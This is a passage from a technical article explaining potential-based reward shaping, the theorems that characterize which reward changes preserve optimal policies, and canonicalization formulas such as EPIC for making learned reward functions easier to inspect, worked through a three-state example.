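# Removing potential shaping from learned reward functions before people inspect them

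## Potential shaping and why raw reward values mislead

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to get as high a score as it can. The score comes from a reward function, which assigns a number to every step the agent takes. Potential shaping changes almost all of these numbers without changing which behaviour earns the most. Engineers have long added shaping terms on purpose to make tasks quicker to learn. But when a neural network learns a reward function from human data, it can end up with a shaping term that nobody intended. A person who plots the network's outputs to find out what it rewards may then see mostly that term. Researchers have developed formulas that convert all rewards differing only by shaping to one standard form, and methods that search among those rewards for the one that is easiest to read.

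### States, returns and policies

At each moment the agent is in a *state*, a full description of its situation, such as the square it occupies on a grid or the position and speed of a car. It takes an *action*, and the environment moves it to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. Each such step is a *transition*, written $(s, a, s')$ for the state, action and next state. The reward function $R$ assigns each transition a number, $R(s,a,s')$. This setup is called a Markov decision process.

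An agent that went only by the next reward would do badly at most tasks. What it should maximise is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards along the way, with later ones counting for less:

$$R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in every state. Because chance can affect the return at several points, the fair way to compare policies is by expected return, the average return over all possible outcomes. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return, and more than one policy can be optimal.

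### Why people learn rewards and then inspect them

The reward is easy to write down for a game with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two robot tasks where it is hard, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. The alternative is a *reward network*, a neural network that learns from data to output a reward.

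The data mostly take one of two forms. With demonstrations, an algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal or close to it. With preferences, people choose between examples. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of an agent at work, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Their model adds up the network's rewards $\hat r$ over each clip and turns the two totals into a probability that a person picks the first:

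$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r \text{ over clip 1}}}{e^{\sum \hat r \text{ over clip 1}} + e^{\sum \hat r \text{ over clip 2}}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If the clips are equally long, adding 3 to the reward of every step doesn't change the predictions, so the data don't determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues shifted the outputs to an average of zero before training the agent on them. The freedom to choose a zero point is harmless and easy to spot, but shaping is a much larger freedom of the same kind.

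People commonly check a learned reward network by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) lists several problems with this method. Training often takes a lot of computation. If the policy behaves badly, the fault may lie with the training rather than the reward. The policy can also behave well even when the reward is wrong. Suppose a person ranks three destinations, and the learned reward has the right favourite but swaps the other two. The trained agent goes to the favourite, so the error shows only when that destination becomes unreachable and the agent heads for the one the person likes least.

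Looking at the reward network before any policy exists avoids these problems. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, add that the reward may be easier to understand than the policy, since a goal can be simple when the means of reaching it are not. They trained a reward network on pictures of a small grid world where the agent gets a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The network closely matched the true reward on the kind of transitions it had trained on. But when they removed the goal block from the picture, the network output close to 1, as if the agent had just reached the goal. Apparently it had learned to give a high reward whenever no goal was visible. Watching an agent that reached its goal every time would not have revealed this.

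In the same experiment, with goal blocks in two corners, the network's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative when it was not on one. The true rewards are 1 and 0. Policies trained on the network's wrong values nevertheless did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true ones, presumably because reaching a goal still earned more reward than not reaching it. Michaud and colleagues found that their inspection tools flagged such harmless changes along with serious ones, and they related the problem to a 1999 result about reward changes that leave the optimal policy unchanged.

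### The definition, and why the shaping cancels

Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state one number, its *potential*. Potential shaping replaces the reward $R$ by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this form standard, though the course notes *Reward Shaping* point to earlier work by Porteus in 1975. If we think of $\Phi$ as height, the agent gets a bonus for stepping uphill and a penalty for stepping downhill. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which applies the idea to robot locomotion, explains that an ordinary bonus rewards the agent for the current level of $\Phi$, while a potential-based bonus rewards it for increasing $\Phi$.

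The contrast matters because a bonus for the current level can lead the agent to collect the bonus instead of doing the task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that should ride a bicycle to a distant goal and gets a small extra reward for keeping its balance. These bonuses add up, and if turning towards the goal is risky, the optimal policy may be to ride in circles. Similarly, a robot footballer with a bonus for getting the ball can end up collecting touches instead of trying to score. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. An agent can't accumulate a potential-based bonus by repeating a loop, because it loses whatever it gained when the potential falls back to its earlier level.

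The proof takes a few lines. Along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ the shaping terms, each with its discount, add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big].$$

Every state in the middle of the trajectory contributes twice, with a plus sign as the end of one step and with a minus sign as the start of the next, and the power of $\gamma$ is the same both times. These pairs cancel (the sum "telescopes"), which leaves

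$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Because the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Over an infinite trajectory, shaping therefore changes the return by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The agent does not choose that state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.

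When an episode ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return, so an agent could increase its return just by finishing in a state with high potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the potential of a terminal state to be zero.

Two rewards are *equivalent* if they differ only by potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues also allow multiplication by a positive number, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged too. If $\gamma$ is below 1, adding a constant $c$ to every reward is potential shaping with the potential $c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other additive change is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged unless one knows more about the environment.

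### Three states, before and after

Suppose an environment has three states, A, B and G. In each state, the agent can choose to stay or move to either of the others. The discount factor is 0.9. Moving from B to G gives a reward of 1, and the other eight transitions give a reward of 0.

**Original reward**

| From | to A | to B | to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

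Suppose we shape this reward with the potentials $\Phi(A)=0$, $\Phi(B)=5$ and $\Phi(G)=10$. The step from A to B gains $0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$. The step from B to G already had a reward of 1 and gains $0.9 \times 10 - 5 = 4$, for a total of 5. Staying in G gains $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$.

**The same reward after shaping**

| From | to A | to B | to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| B | −5 | −0.5 | 5 |
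| G | −10 | −5.5 | −1 |

In the original reward, moving from B to G earns 1, jumping from A to G earns nothing, and leaving G carries no penalty. The optimal policy leaves G at once, because going back to B lets it collect the 1 again on the following step. Someone who saw only the second table would probably conclude, mostly wrongly, that the agent should stay in G, that the best move is straight from A to G, and that leaving G is a serious mistake, with a penalty of 10 for going back to A. In that table, the move from B to G earns 5, well below the jump from A to G and barely above the 4.5 for a step that originally earned zero.

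Shaping doesn't change the return of a plan that starts in A, because A has potential 0. An agent that jumps from A to G and stays there gets 9 at once and then −1 on every later step. The discounted penalties sum to −9, so the return is 0, as it was under the original reward. If the agent goes from A to B to G and then stays, it gets $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$ from the first two steps and −8.1 from the rest, for a return of 0.9, which also matches the original. Going from A to B and then alternating between G and B forever has a return of about 4.74 under either table. For an agent that starts in B, shaping lowers the return of every plan by 5, so the plans keep the same order.

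None of this makes the second table wrong, but nobody could work out the right policy from it by looking at one cell at a time, which is more or less how people read a plot.

### How shaping gets into a learned reward

People who give feedback on an agent's behaviour tend to reward progress towards a goal. In Enduro, an Atari driving game, an agent that acts at random has great difficulty overtaking other cars, so it seldom learns that overtaking is the goal. Christiano and colleagues report that their human labellers tended to favour clips that showed any progress towards passing a car. An agent trained on the resulting reward network beat one trained by a standard algorithm on the game's own reward. Something similar happened with the Ant, a simulated walking robot. Labellers were asked to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and their feedback worked significantly better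 than artificial feedback computed from the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues call this shaping, in the loose sense of a useful hint. It is less clear whether it is *potential* shaping. Nobody asked the labellers to reward improvement and penalize decline at matching rates, and a labeller who likes to see the robot upright is rewarding a state, not a change in state, as in the bicycle example. Some of the reward people add this way will cancel out over a trajectory, and some may really change the task.

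Fitting the reward network may also add shaping. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, which contain no human habits, simulated robots trained on the learned reward did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues say this is perhaps because a reward network gives positive values to any behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. If so, the network has moved some of the reward to earlier steps, as a potential does when it rises on the way to a goal.

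Some kinds of data cannot distinguish equivalent rewards, however much one collects. Demonstrations are the clearest example. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies, so a perfect demonstrator would act the same way under all of them. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude that an algorithm given only optimal behaviour cannot in general choose between them. How well preferences can distinguish equivalent rewards depends on which stretches of behaviour people compare, as Skalse and colleagues work out in detail.

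Fu and colleagues also show which shaping term to expect. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent's reward comes from the classifier. In the simplest version, the learned reward ends up as the *advantage*, which is the value of taking an action minus the value of the current state. "Value" here means the expected return from there on under the optimal policy. When each action has only one possible outcome, the advantage is $R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, where $V^*$ is the optimal value of a state. This is the true reward shaped with $V^*$ as the potential.

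For the three states the effect is drastic. The optimal values are about 4.74 for A, 5.26 for B and 4.74 for G. If one shapes the original reward with these numbers, the steps from A to B, from B to G and from G to B all come out at exactly 0, and the other six transitions get something between −0.47 and −1. The reward of 1 has gone. What remains is a table of how much each mistake costs, from which it is easy to see what the expert does and very hard to see what the expert wants. (Fu and colleagues use a version of the return that also pays the agent for some randomness, so in their setting the best moves would not land on exactly zero.)

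### How to read the plots

A single heatmap can show the entire reward function on a small grid. Gleave and colleagues draw such heatmaps for a three-by-three grid, and Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, draw them for a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell is a state and contains four triangles and a circle. The colour of each triangle shows the reward for moving out of the cell in that direction, and the colour of the circle shows the reward for staying put. Because the triangles belong to the cell the agent leaves, a reward for arriving somewhere appears in the neighbouring cells, in the triangles that touch the destination.

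Two triangles that meet at a shared edge therefore represent the same move in opposite directions. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first and $\gamma\Phi(s) - \Phi(s')$ to the second. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, these are nearly opposite numbers, so where the potential differs between the two cells, one triangle turns warm and the other cold. The circles hardly change, since shaping adds only $(\gamma-1)\Phi(s)$ to staying put. The second table has the same pattern: shaping adds 4.5 to the step from A to B, subtracts 5 from the step back, and subtracts only 0.5 from waiting in B. Opposite colours across many edges are a reason to suspect shaping, but they don't prove it, because a reward can also favour one direction for good reasons. Comparing heatmaps by eye is also unreliable. Gleave and colleagues print two, Sparse and Dense, that look quite different even though Dense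 is just Sparse after rescaling and shaping.

Most environments have far too many transitions to show in a heatmap. For mountain car, a standard test in which a car has to get up a hill, Jenner and Gleave instead plot reward over time. They let an expert policy drive and plot the reward network's output at every step for five episodes. Michaud and colleagues made similar curves for two Atari games, using reward networks trained with the score visible on the screen and then tested on games with the score removed. For Breakout, the curve still went to 1 at the right moments and stayed at 0 in between. For Seaquest, it became far noisier, which fits their other finding that the Seaquest network relied most on the score display.

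Shaping distorts these curves as badly as it distorts the heatmaps. In the three-state example, the optimal policy starts in A and then alternates between B and G. Under the original reward, its curve is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, with a spike at each arrival in G. After shaping, the curve for the same six steps is 4.5, 5, −5.5, 5, −5.5, 5, so an expert acting optimally seems to make a serious mistake every other step.

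A curve is also limited to the transitions in the recorded episodes. The distribution of transitions on which somebody evaluates or plots a reward is called the *coverage distribution*, and here it depends entirely on which agent was acting. An expert in the three-state example never jumps from A to G, so the expert's curve would show neither the misleading 9 nor any real error the reward network might have made on that transition.

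## What has been proved about reward changes that never alter the best behaviour

The telescoping sum shows that potential shaping is safe, but leaves open whether other additive terms are too. If they were, a learned reward might also contain them, and a method that removed only potential shaping would leave them behind. In 1999, Ng and colleagues ruled out other safe terms for the case where nothing is known about the environment's transition dynamics. Later work covers how this result changes when something is known about the dynamics, and which harmless reward changes can be detected from each kind of human data.

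### The 1999 theorem in both directions

The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a term $F(s,a,s')$ to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, for every reward and all dynamics, if and only if $F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some potential $\Phi$.

For the "if" half, Ng and colleagues work with the values of single actions instead of whole trajectories. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

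$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for the original reward, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets, gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ in place of $Q^*(s,a)$. This equation has only one solution, so shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$.

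In state B of the three-state example, moving to G is worth 5.26 and staying put is worth 4.74. Shaping with $\Phi(B)=5$ changes these values to 0.26 and −0.26. The gap between them is still 0.53 (the values shown are rounded), and all other gaps between actions in the same state are also unchanged. A policy that is slightly worse than optimal under one reward is therefore worse by exactly the same amount under the other. This is useful because trained agents are seldom exactly optimal.

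The "only if" half means that a term that is not potential shaping changes the optimal policy under *some* dynamics, though not necessarily those of the environment at hand. Suppose the original three-state reward gains a bonus of 0.6 on every transition that ends in B, including staying there. Starting from B, alternating between G and B is then worth 8.11 and staying in B is worth 6, so the best behaviour hasn't changed. If the move from G to B is blocked, the agent has to return through A. Without the bonus, the loop from B to G to A and back is worth 3.69 and staying in B is worth nothing. With the bonus, the loop is worth 5.48 and staying in B is still worth 6, so the best behaviour is now to stay in B, and the agent no longer does the task.

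Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a general argument that is short enough to sketch. Let the true reward be zero everywhere, so that all policies are optimal. If $F$ is safe, they must all still be optimal when $F$ is the only reward. Now take two endless paths from the same state, and choose dynamics under which the agent's actions decide which path it follows. Neither path can collect more of $F$ than the other, since otherwise taking the poorer one would be a mistake. So all endless paths from a state $s$ collect the same discounted total, which we can call $-\Phi(s)$. A path that begins with a step from $s$ to $s'$ collects $F(s,a,s')$ straight away and $\gamma$ times the total from $s'$ after that:

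$$-\Phi(s) = F(s,a,s') - \gamma\Phi(s').$$

Rearranging this gives the formula for potential shaping. Jenner and colleagues also show that a term that is safe in this sense preserves the ranking of all policies.

### Episodes that end

The argument assumes that paths never end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that when an episode stops after $N$ steps, the leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can change which behaviour is best. In its example, the agent chooses between two final states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. Suppose the potential is 0 in the agent's current state, 1,000 in the first final state and 10 in the second. After shaping, entering the first gives $1000\gamma$ and entering the second gives $100 + 10\gamma$. The agent therefore makes the wrong choice whenever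 $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it nearly always is in practice.

Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping term on the last step. This doesn't help, because the sum then stops one state sooner and the leftover depends on the potential of the state just before the end. Skalse and colleagues instead keep the shaping on the last step and give the final state a potential of zero, which works. The last shaping term is then $-\Phi(s_{N-1})$, which cancels the potential the agent has built up on the way. Ng and colleagues have the same condition for tasks without discounting, where they assume a single final state that every policy eventually reaches, whereas Grześ's example needs two final states.

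The condition also covers episodes that a time limit cuts off. A state then needs its usual potential when the agent passes through it and a potential of zero when time runs out there. A reward network that takes only the transition as input gives the same output in both cases. If the agent trains in episodes of fixed length, a term in that output that looks like potential shaping may therefore change the best behaviour, because it can reward the agent for being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

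### When some transitions are known to be impossible

The 1999 proof that only potential shaping is safe assumes that any action might take the agent from any state to any other. Usually we know that some of these transitions are impossible. In a grid world, for example, the agent can't jump across the board, even if we are unsure where the walls are. Knowing this leaves fewer environments in which an added reward term could change the best behaviour, so we might expect more terms to count as safe.

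Jenner and colleagues draw the states as points and every transition that might be possible as an arrow. They prove that shaping with a bounded potential is still the only additive term that is safe under all dynamics that fit this graph, provided that rewards are bounded, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the graph has *distinguishing actions*. This last condition is mild: if arrows lead from $s$ to two different states, then two different actions must be available, one that may lead to the first state and one that may lead to the second. The sketch above needs this condition because it relies on choosing dynamics under which the agent controls its path.

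A grid world with unknown walls meets the condition because the agent has a separate action for each neighbouring cell. If each state instead offers only one action, which leads to a random next state, there is only one policy, so no added reward term can change the best behaviour.

Jenner and colleagues get these results by treating shaping as a gradient. In physics, the energy needed to lift an object depends on its starting and final heights, not on the route between them. On a graph, the ordinary gradient of $\Phi$ along an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Including the discount factor gives the shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and the return of a path corresponds to an integral along it. They use the same analogy to arrive at a known extension in which the potential also depends on time, so the shaping term is $\gamma\Phi(s',t+1) - \Phi(s,t)$.

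### The curl test

In vector calculus, the curl is a standard check for whether a field is a gradient. Jenner and colleagues define a version for rewards using a *diamond*, a pair of two-step paths with the same start and end. The curl is the discounted reward along one path minus the discounted reward along the other. Shaping adds $\gamma^2\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$ to both, so shaping does not change the curl. If a reward consists only of shaping, the curl of every diamond is zero.

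In the three-state example, compare going from A to B to G with jumping from A to G and waiting there for a step:

$$\big[R(A,B) + 0.9\,R(B,G)\big] - \big[R(A,G) + 0.9\,R(G,G)\big].$$

The original reward gives $0.9 - 0 = 0.9$. The shaped table, despite its large and misleading numbers, gives $(4.5 + 4.5) - (9 - 0.9) = 0.9$. Even the advantage table from the discussion of AIRL, where the reward of 1 seemed to have disappeared, gives $0 - (-0.9) = 0.9$. Under all three rewards, the route through B is better than the jump by 0.9, and one can calculate this from any of them without knowing the potential. Because the answer isn't zero, none of the three is pure shaping. To check whether two rewards are equivalent, one can apply the test to the difference between them.

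A curl of zero on every diamond proves that a reward is pure shaping only if there are enough diamonds. Jenner and colleagues require that any two transitions from the same state can continue to a common next state. They then fill the area between two endless paths with diamonds and add up the discounted curls. The sum equals the difference between the two returns, apart from an edge term that shrinks to zero. A grid world where the agent can undo every move in one step meets the requirement, since both moves can continue back to the starting cell. A world with one-way corridors may not. If a corridor forks and the branches rejoin only after three steps, no diamond spans the fork, and one branch could give 100 more reward than the other without the test detecting it.

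Each diamond gives one number about one pair of paths, and even a small environment has a great many diamonds. A plot should show a single reward that represents the whole equivalence class, and Jenner and colleagues build one with a related operator, the divergence.

### Changes that are safe only under fixed dynamics

So far, we have called a change safe only if it preserves the best behaviour under many different dynamics. Many more changes are safe in a single environment whose transition probabilities are all known. Skalse and colleagues catalogue them. The most important one for interpreting a reward is *S'-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward of that state and action the same.

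Suppose state A has an extra action, a leap, that lands in B with probability 0.8 and in G with probability 0.2, with reward 0 in both cases. If the rewards become −1 for landing in B and 4 for landing in G, the expected reward of leaping is still $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 4 = 0$, so every policy keeps its expected return. Yet a plot of the new reward would show a penalty for B and a large bonus for G, both absent from the original. This change can't be potential shaping, because the ordinary moves from A to B and from A to G keep their old rewards, whereas potential shaping adds the same amount to a transition whichever action caused it.

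S'-redistribution also allows any change to the reward of an impossible transition, because such a transition contributes nothing to the expected reward. In an environment where every action has only one possible outcome, these are the only changes it allows. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute.

S'-redistribution is no longer harmless when the dynamics change. If the leap starts to land in B and G equally often, its expected reward under the altered reward function rises to 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that this effect has no limit. For any training environment and any new one, we can choose any expected rewards for the states and actions whose transition probabilities have changed, and some redistributed reward will produce them in the new environment while matching the original exactly in training.

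The theorem does not limit how large the rewards can be. Suppose the probabilities of the leap's two outcomes shift only from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.79 and 0.21. For the expected reward to be 0 before the shift and 10 after it, the two outcomes must have rewards of −200 and 800. A reward network would probably not produce such values by accident, so small shifts are less dangerous in practice than one might conclude from the theorem.

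The broadest class consists of all changes that keep the same actions optimal in every state. Skalse and colleagues describe it with a function $\Psi$, which can be chosen freely and gives the new optimal value of each state. The expected reward of an optimal action must equal $\Psi$ at the current state minus the expected discounted $\Psi$ at the next state. Every other action must earn less than this difference, by any amount. With $\Psi = 0$ in the three-state example, the moves from A to B, from B to G and from G to B must earn 0, and the other six can earn any negative numbers, such as $-0.01$ for the jump from A to G and $-1{,}000$ for waiting in G.

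### What demonstrations leave undetermined

A learning algorithm cannot distinguish between two rewards that would produce the same data. For each of many kinds of data, Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to the reward would be undetectable even with unlimited data. The table gives their results for four kinds.

| Data | What can change in the reward without changing the data |
|---|---|
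| Optimal policy, including all tied actions | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational policy | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping, if all starting states have the same potential; rewards of transitions the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions |

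All the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies, so any of them will work if the goal is only to train an agent in the same environment. Having many possible rewards is a problem, however, for someone who wants to read the learned one.

Optimal demonstrations constrain the reward function the least. They show which actions are best but not by how much, so an observer can't distinguish a mistake that lowers the return by 0.01 from one that lowers it by 1,000. If the observer sees only the expert's trajectories and not the whole policy, the reward in states the expert never visits can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make a detour into those states worthwhile.

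A demonstrator who makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does. In the standard "Boltzmann-rational" model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta A^*(s,a)}$, where $A^*$ is the advantage and $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. Worse mistakes are therefore rarer. With $\beta = 5$ in the three-state example, the advantage gap of 0.53 between moving to G and staying in B makes the demonstrator move about 14 times as often as it stays. An observer who knows $\beta$ can calculate the gap from these frequencies.

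But the observer can recover only these gaps in value between actions in the same state. The Bellman argument showed that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gaps, and S'-redistribution doesn't change the values at all. Skalse and colleagues prove that these two are the only changes to the reward that the observer can't detect. They get the same result for demonstrators who maximise a return that includes a bonus for acting randomly, which is the usual assumption behind AIRL.

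Skalse and Abate (2024) build on these results in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that earlier analyses missed some of the structure because they let the reward depend only on the state, or only on the state and action. One of these analyses, by Cao and colleagues in 2021, found that demonstrations from several environments reduce the ambiguity. When the reward also depends on the next state, such demonstrations help with only one of the two ambiguities. A second environment with different odds for the leap would expose the redistributed reward, but not shaping, which leaves the gaps between actions unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor. To recover an unshaped reward from demonstrations, AIRL has to add assumptions about the form of the reward and about the environment.

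These results assume that people behave as modelled. Skalse and Abate cite evidence from the behavioural sciences that they don't. For instance, people discount the future differently from the standard formula and often care about risk as well as the average outcome. An algorithm with the wrong model of the demonstrator can infer a reward that differs from the true one by more than shaping and S'-redistribution, and no method for removing shaping will correct that extra difference.

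### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose judges compare whole trajectories, and the probability of each choice follows Christiano and colleagues' formula, with discounted returns instead of undiscounted totals. Shaping changes the return of an endless trajectory by $-\Phi(s_0)$. If two trajectories start in the same state, their returns change by the same amount, so the choice probabilities stay the same. If they start in different states, the probabilities stay the same only if those states have equal potentials. The potentials of all the other states can take any value. If every episode of the three-state example starts in A, the misleading second table therefore fits the judges' choices exactly as well as the original.

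Comparisons of fragments constrain the reward much more. Shaping adds $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return of a fragment that stops before the episode ends, and this amount generally differs between fragments. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough noisy comparisons of fragments of all lengths fully determine the reward of every possible transition. The simplest case compares a single transition with an empty fragment, which has a return of 0. The judge chooses the transition with probability $e^{R}/(e^{R}+1)$, so $R$ can be calculated directly from that probability. For the jump from A to G, the probability is 50% under the original reward and 99.99% under the shaped one.

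Nobody asks judges to compare a clip with nothing. Christiano and colleagues compared clips of the same length, and Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when length is limited. For shaping, a short argument answers most of that question. If two clips of equal length differ only in their first state, that state's only contribution to the shaping total is $-\Phi$, so shaping changes the difference between the clips by the difference between the two potentials. Jumping from A to G and waiting in G for a step both earn a reward of 0 under the original reward function, so a judge should choose each half the time. Under the shaped function they have rewards of 9 and −1, so the judge should choose the jump almost every time. Every state in the example can lead to G, so clips of equal length determine all the potentials up to a shared constant, which adds the same number to every reward.

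In some environments, some shaping goes undetected. Suppose an agent on a chessboard has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, and white squares have a potential of 1 and black squares a potential of 0. A white square and a black one never have a neighbour in common, so the argument above can't be used to compare them. Each step off a white square loses 1 and each step off a black square gains $\gamma$. If all clips have the same even number of steps and the judges' model adds up rewards without discounting, every clip's total changes by the same amount. A single odd clip length would make the shaping detectable. This doesn't look like a serious obstacle.

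So comparisons of fragments constrain the reward more tightly than demonstrations or comparisons of whole trajectories. If a network trained on plenty of varied clips contains shaping, the most likely reason is that the judges' choices contained it too. A judge who prefers the jump from A to G over waiting in G, because the jump looks like progress, has a real preference about clips, and a network that outputs 9 for the jump and −1 for waiting has fitted it correctly. Removing the shaping discards something the judge expressed, although it doesn't change which policy is best.

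Shaping may come from gaps in the data or from the fitting, as well as from the judges. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of every possible fragment, but real clips show only what the agent happened to do, so the data don't constrain the reward for transitions it never made. Christiano and colleagues learned one reward from artificial comparisons, without human judges, so any shaping in it must have come from such gaps or from the fitting.

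Judges' choices would normally rule out shaping even if they contained no noise. Skalse and colleagues find that choices made without mistakes contain less information than noisy ones, because they give only the order of the fragments and not the distances between them. Multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes that order. In some environments, neither does stretching the reward unevenly, as long as larger rewards stay larger and zero stays zero, though this can change the optimal policy when outcomes depend on chance. Shaping usually does change the order, as it does for the jump to G and the wait in G.

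## Formulas that turn every equivalent reward into one standard form

One can remove shaping from a learned reward network, whatever its source, without knowing the potential. A potential has one free number per state, so a rule that imposes one suitable condition per state fixes all of these numbers and turns all equivalent rewards into the same reward. Such a rule is a *canonicalization*, and the reward it returns is the *canonical form*. In the three-state example, the reward table has nine entries and the potential has three free numbers, so equivalent tables have only six independent numbers in common. Researchers have proposed several canonicalizations, which return different tables.

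### The EPIC formula

Gleave and colleagues designed their rule as the first half of EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions. It needs a probability distribution over states and another over actions, which the user chooses. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two independent draws from the first and $A$ a draw from the second. The canonical form of $R$ is then

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

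The formula takes the reward of the transition, adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$, and subtracts both the average reward for leaving $s$ and the discounted average reward over all transitions.

Suppose the reward already contains shaping with a potential $\Phi$, whose average over the chosen state distribution is $\bar\Phi$. The shaping changes the four terms as follows.

| Term | Change due to shaping |
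|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| $+\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')]$ | $\gamma^2\bar\Phi - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| $-\,\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ | $-\gamma\bar\Phi + \Phi(s)$ |
| $-\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')]$ | $-\gamma^2\bar\Phi + \gamma\bar\Phi$ |

Every quantity in the right-hand column appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the changes sum to zero. $S$ and $S'$ must come from the same distribution; otherwise the two $\gamma\bar\Phi$ terms would be averages over different states and would not cancel.

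With the three states weighted equally, the average reward for leaving B in the original table is 1/3, the averages for A and G are 0, and the overall average is 1/9. The standardized reward for moving from B to G is therefore $1 + 0 - 0.333 - 0.1 = 0.567$. In the shaped table, the averages for A, B and G are 4.5, −0.167 and −5.5, and the overall average is −0.389. The standardized reward for the same move is $5 - 4.95 + 0.167 + 0.35 = 0.567$. The other eight standardized rewards also match.

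**EPIC canonical form of both tables**

| From | to A | to B | to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.433 | −0.133 | 0.567 |
| G | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Each row adds up to zero, which satisfies EPIC's condition that the average reward for leaving each state is zero under the chosen weights. When $\gamma$ is below 1, only one member of each family of equivalent rewards meets this condition.

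The large numbers from the shaped table are gone, and the move from B to G is again the best one. But the original table had eight zeros and this one has none, because a canonical form is unique but not necessarily simple. The 0.2 for moving from A to B comes from the chance that an agent moving at random from B will go to G, which adds $0.9 \times 1/3 = 0.3$, minus the 0.1 that the formula subtracts everywhere. A reader who doesn't know this could easily mistake the 0.2 for a small reward for visiting B.

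### Weights and errors

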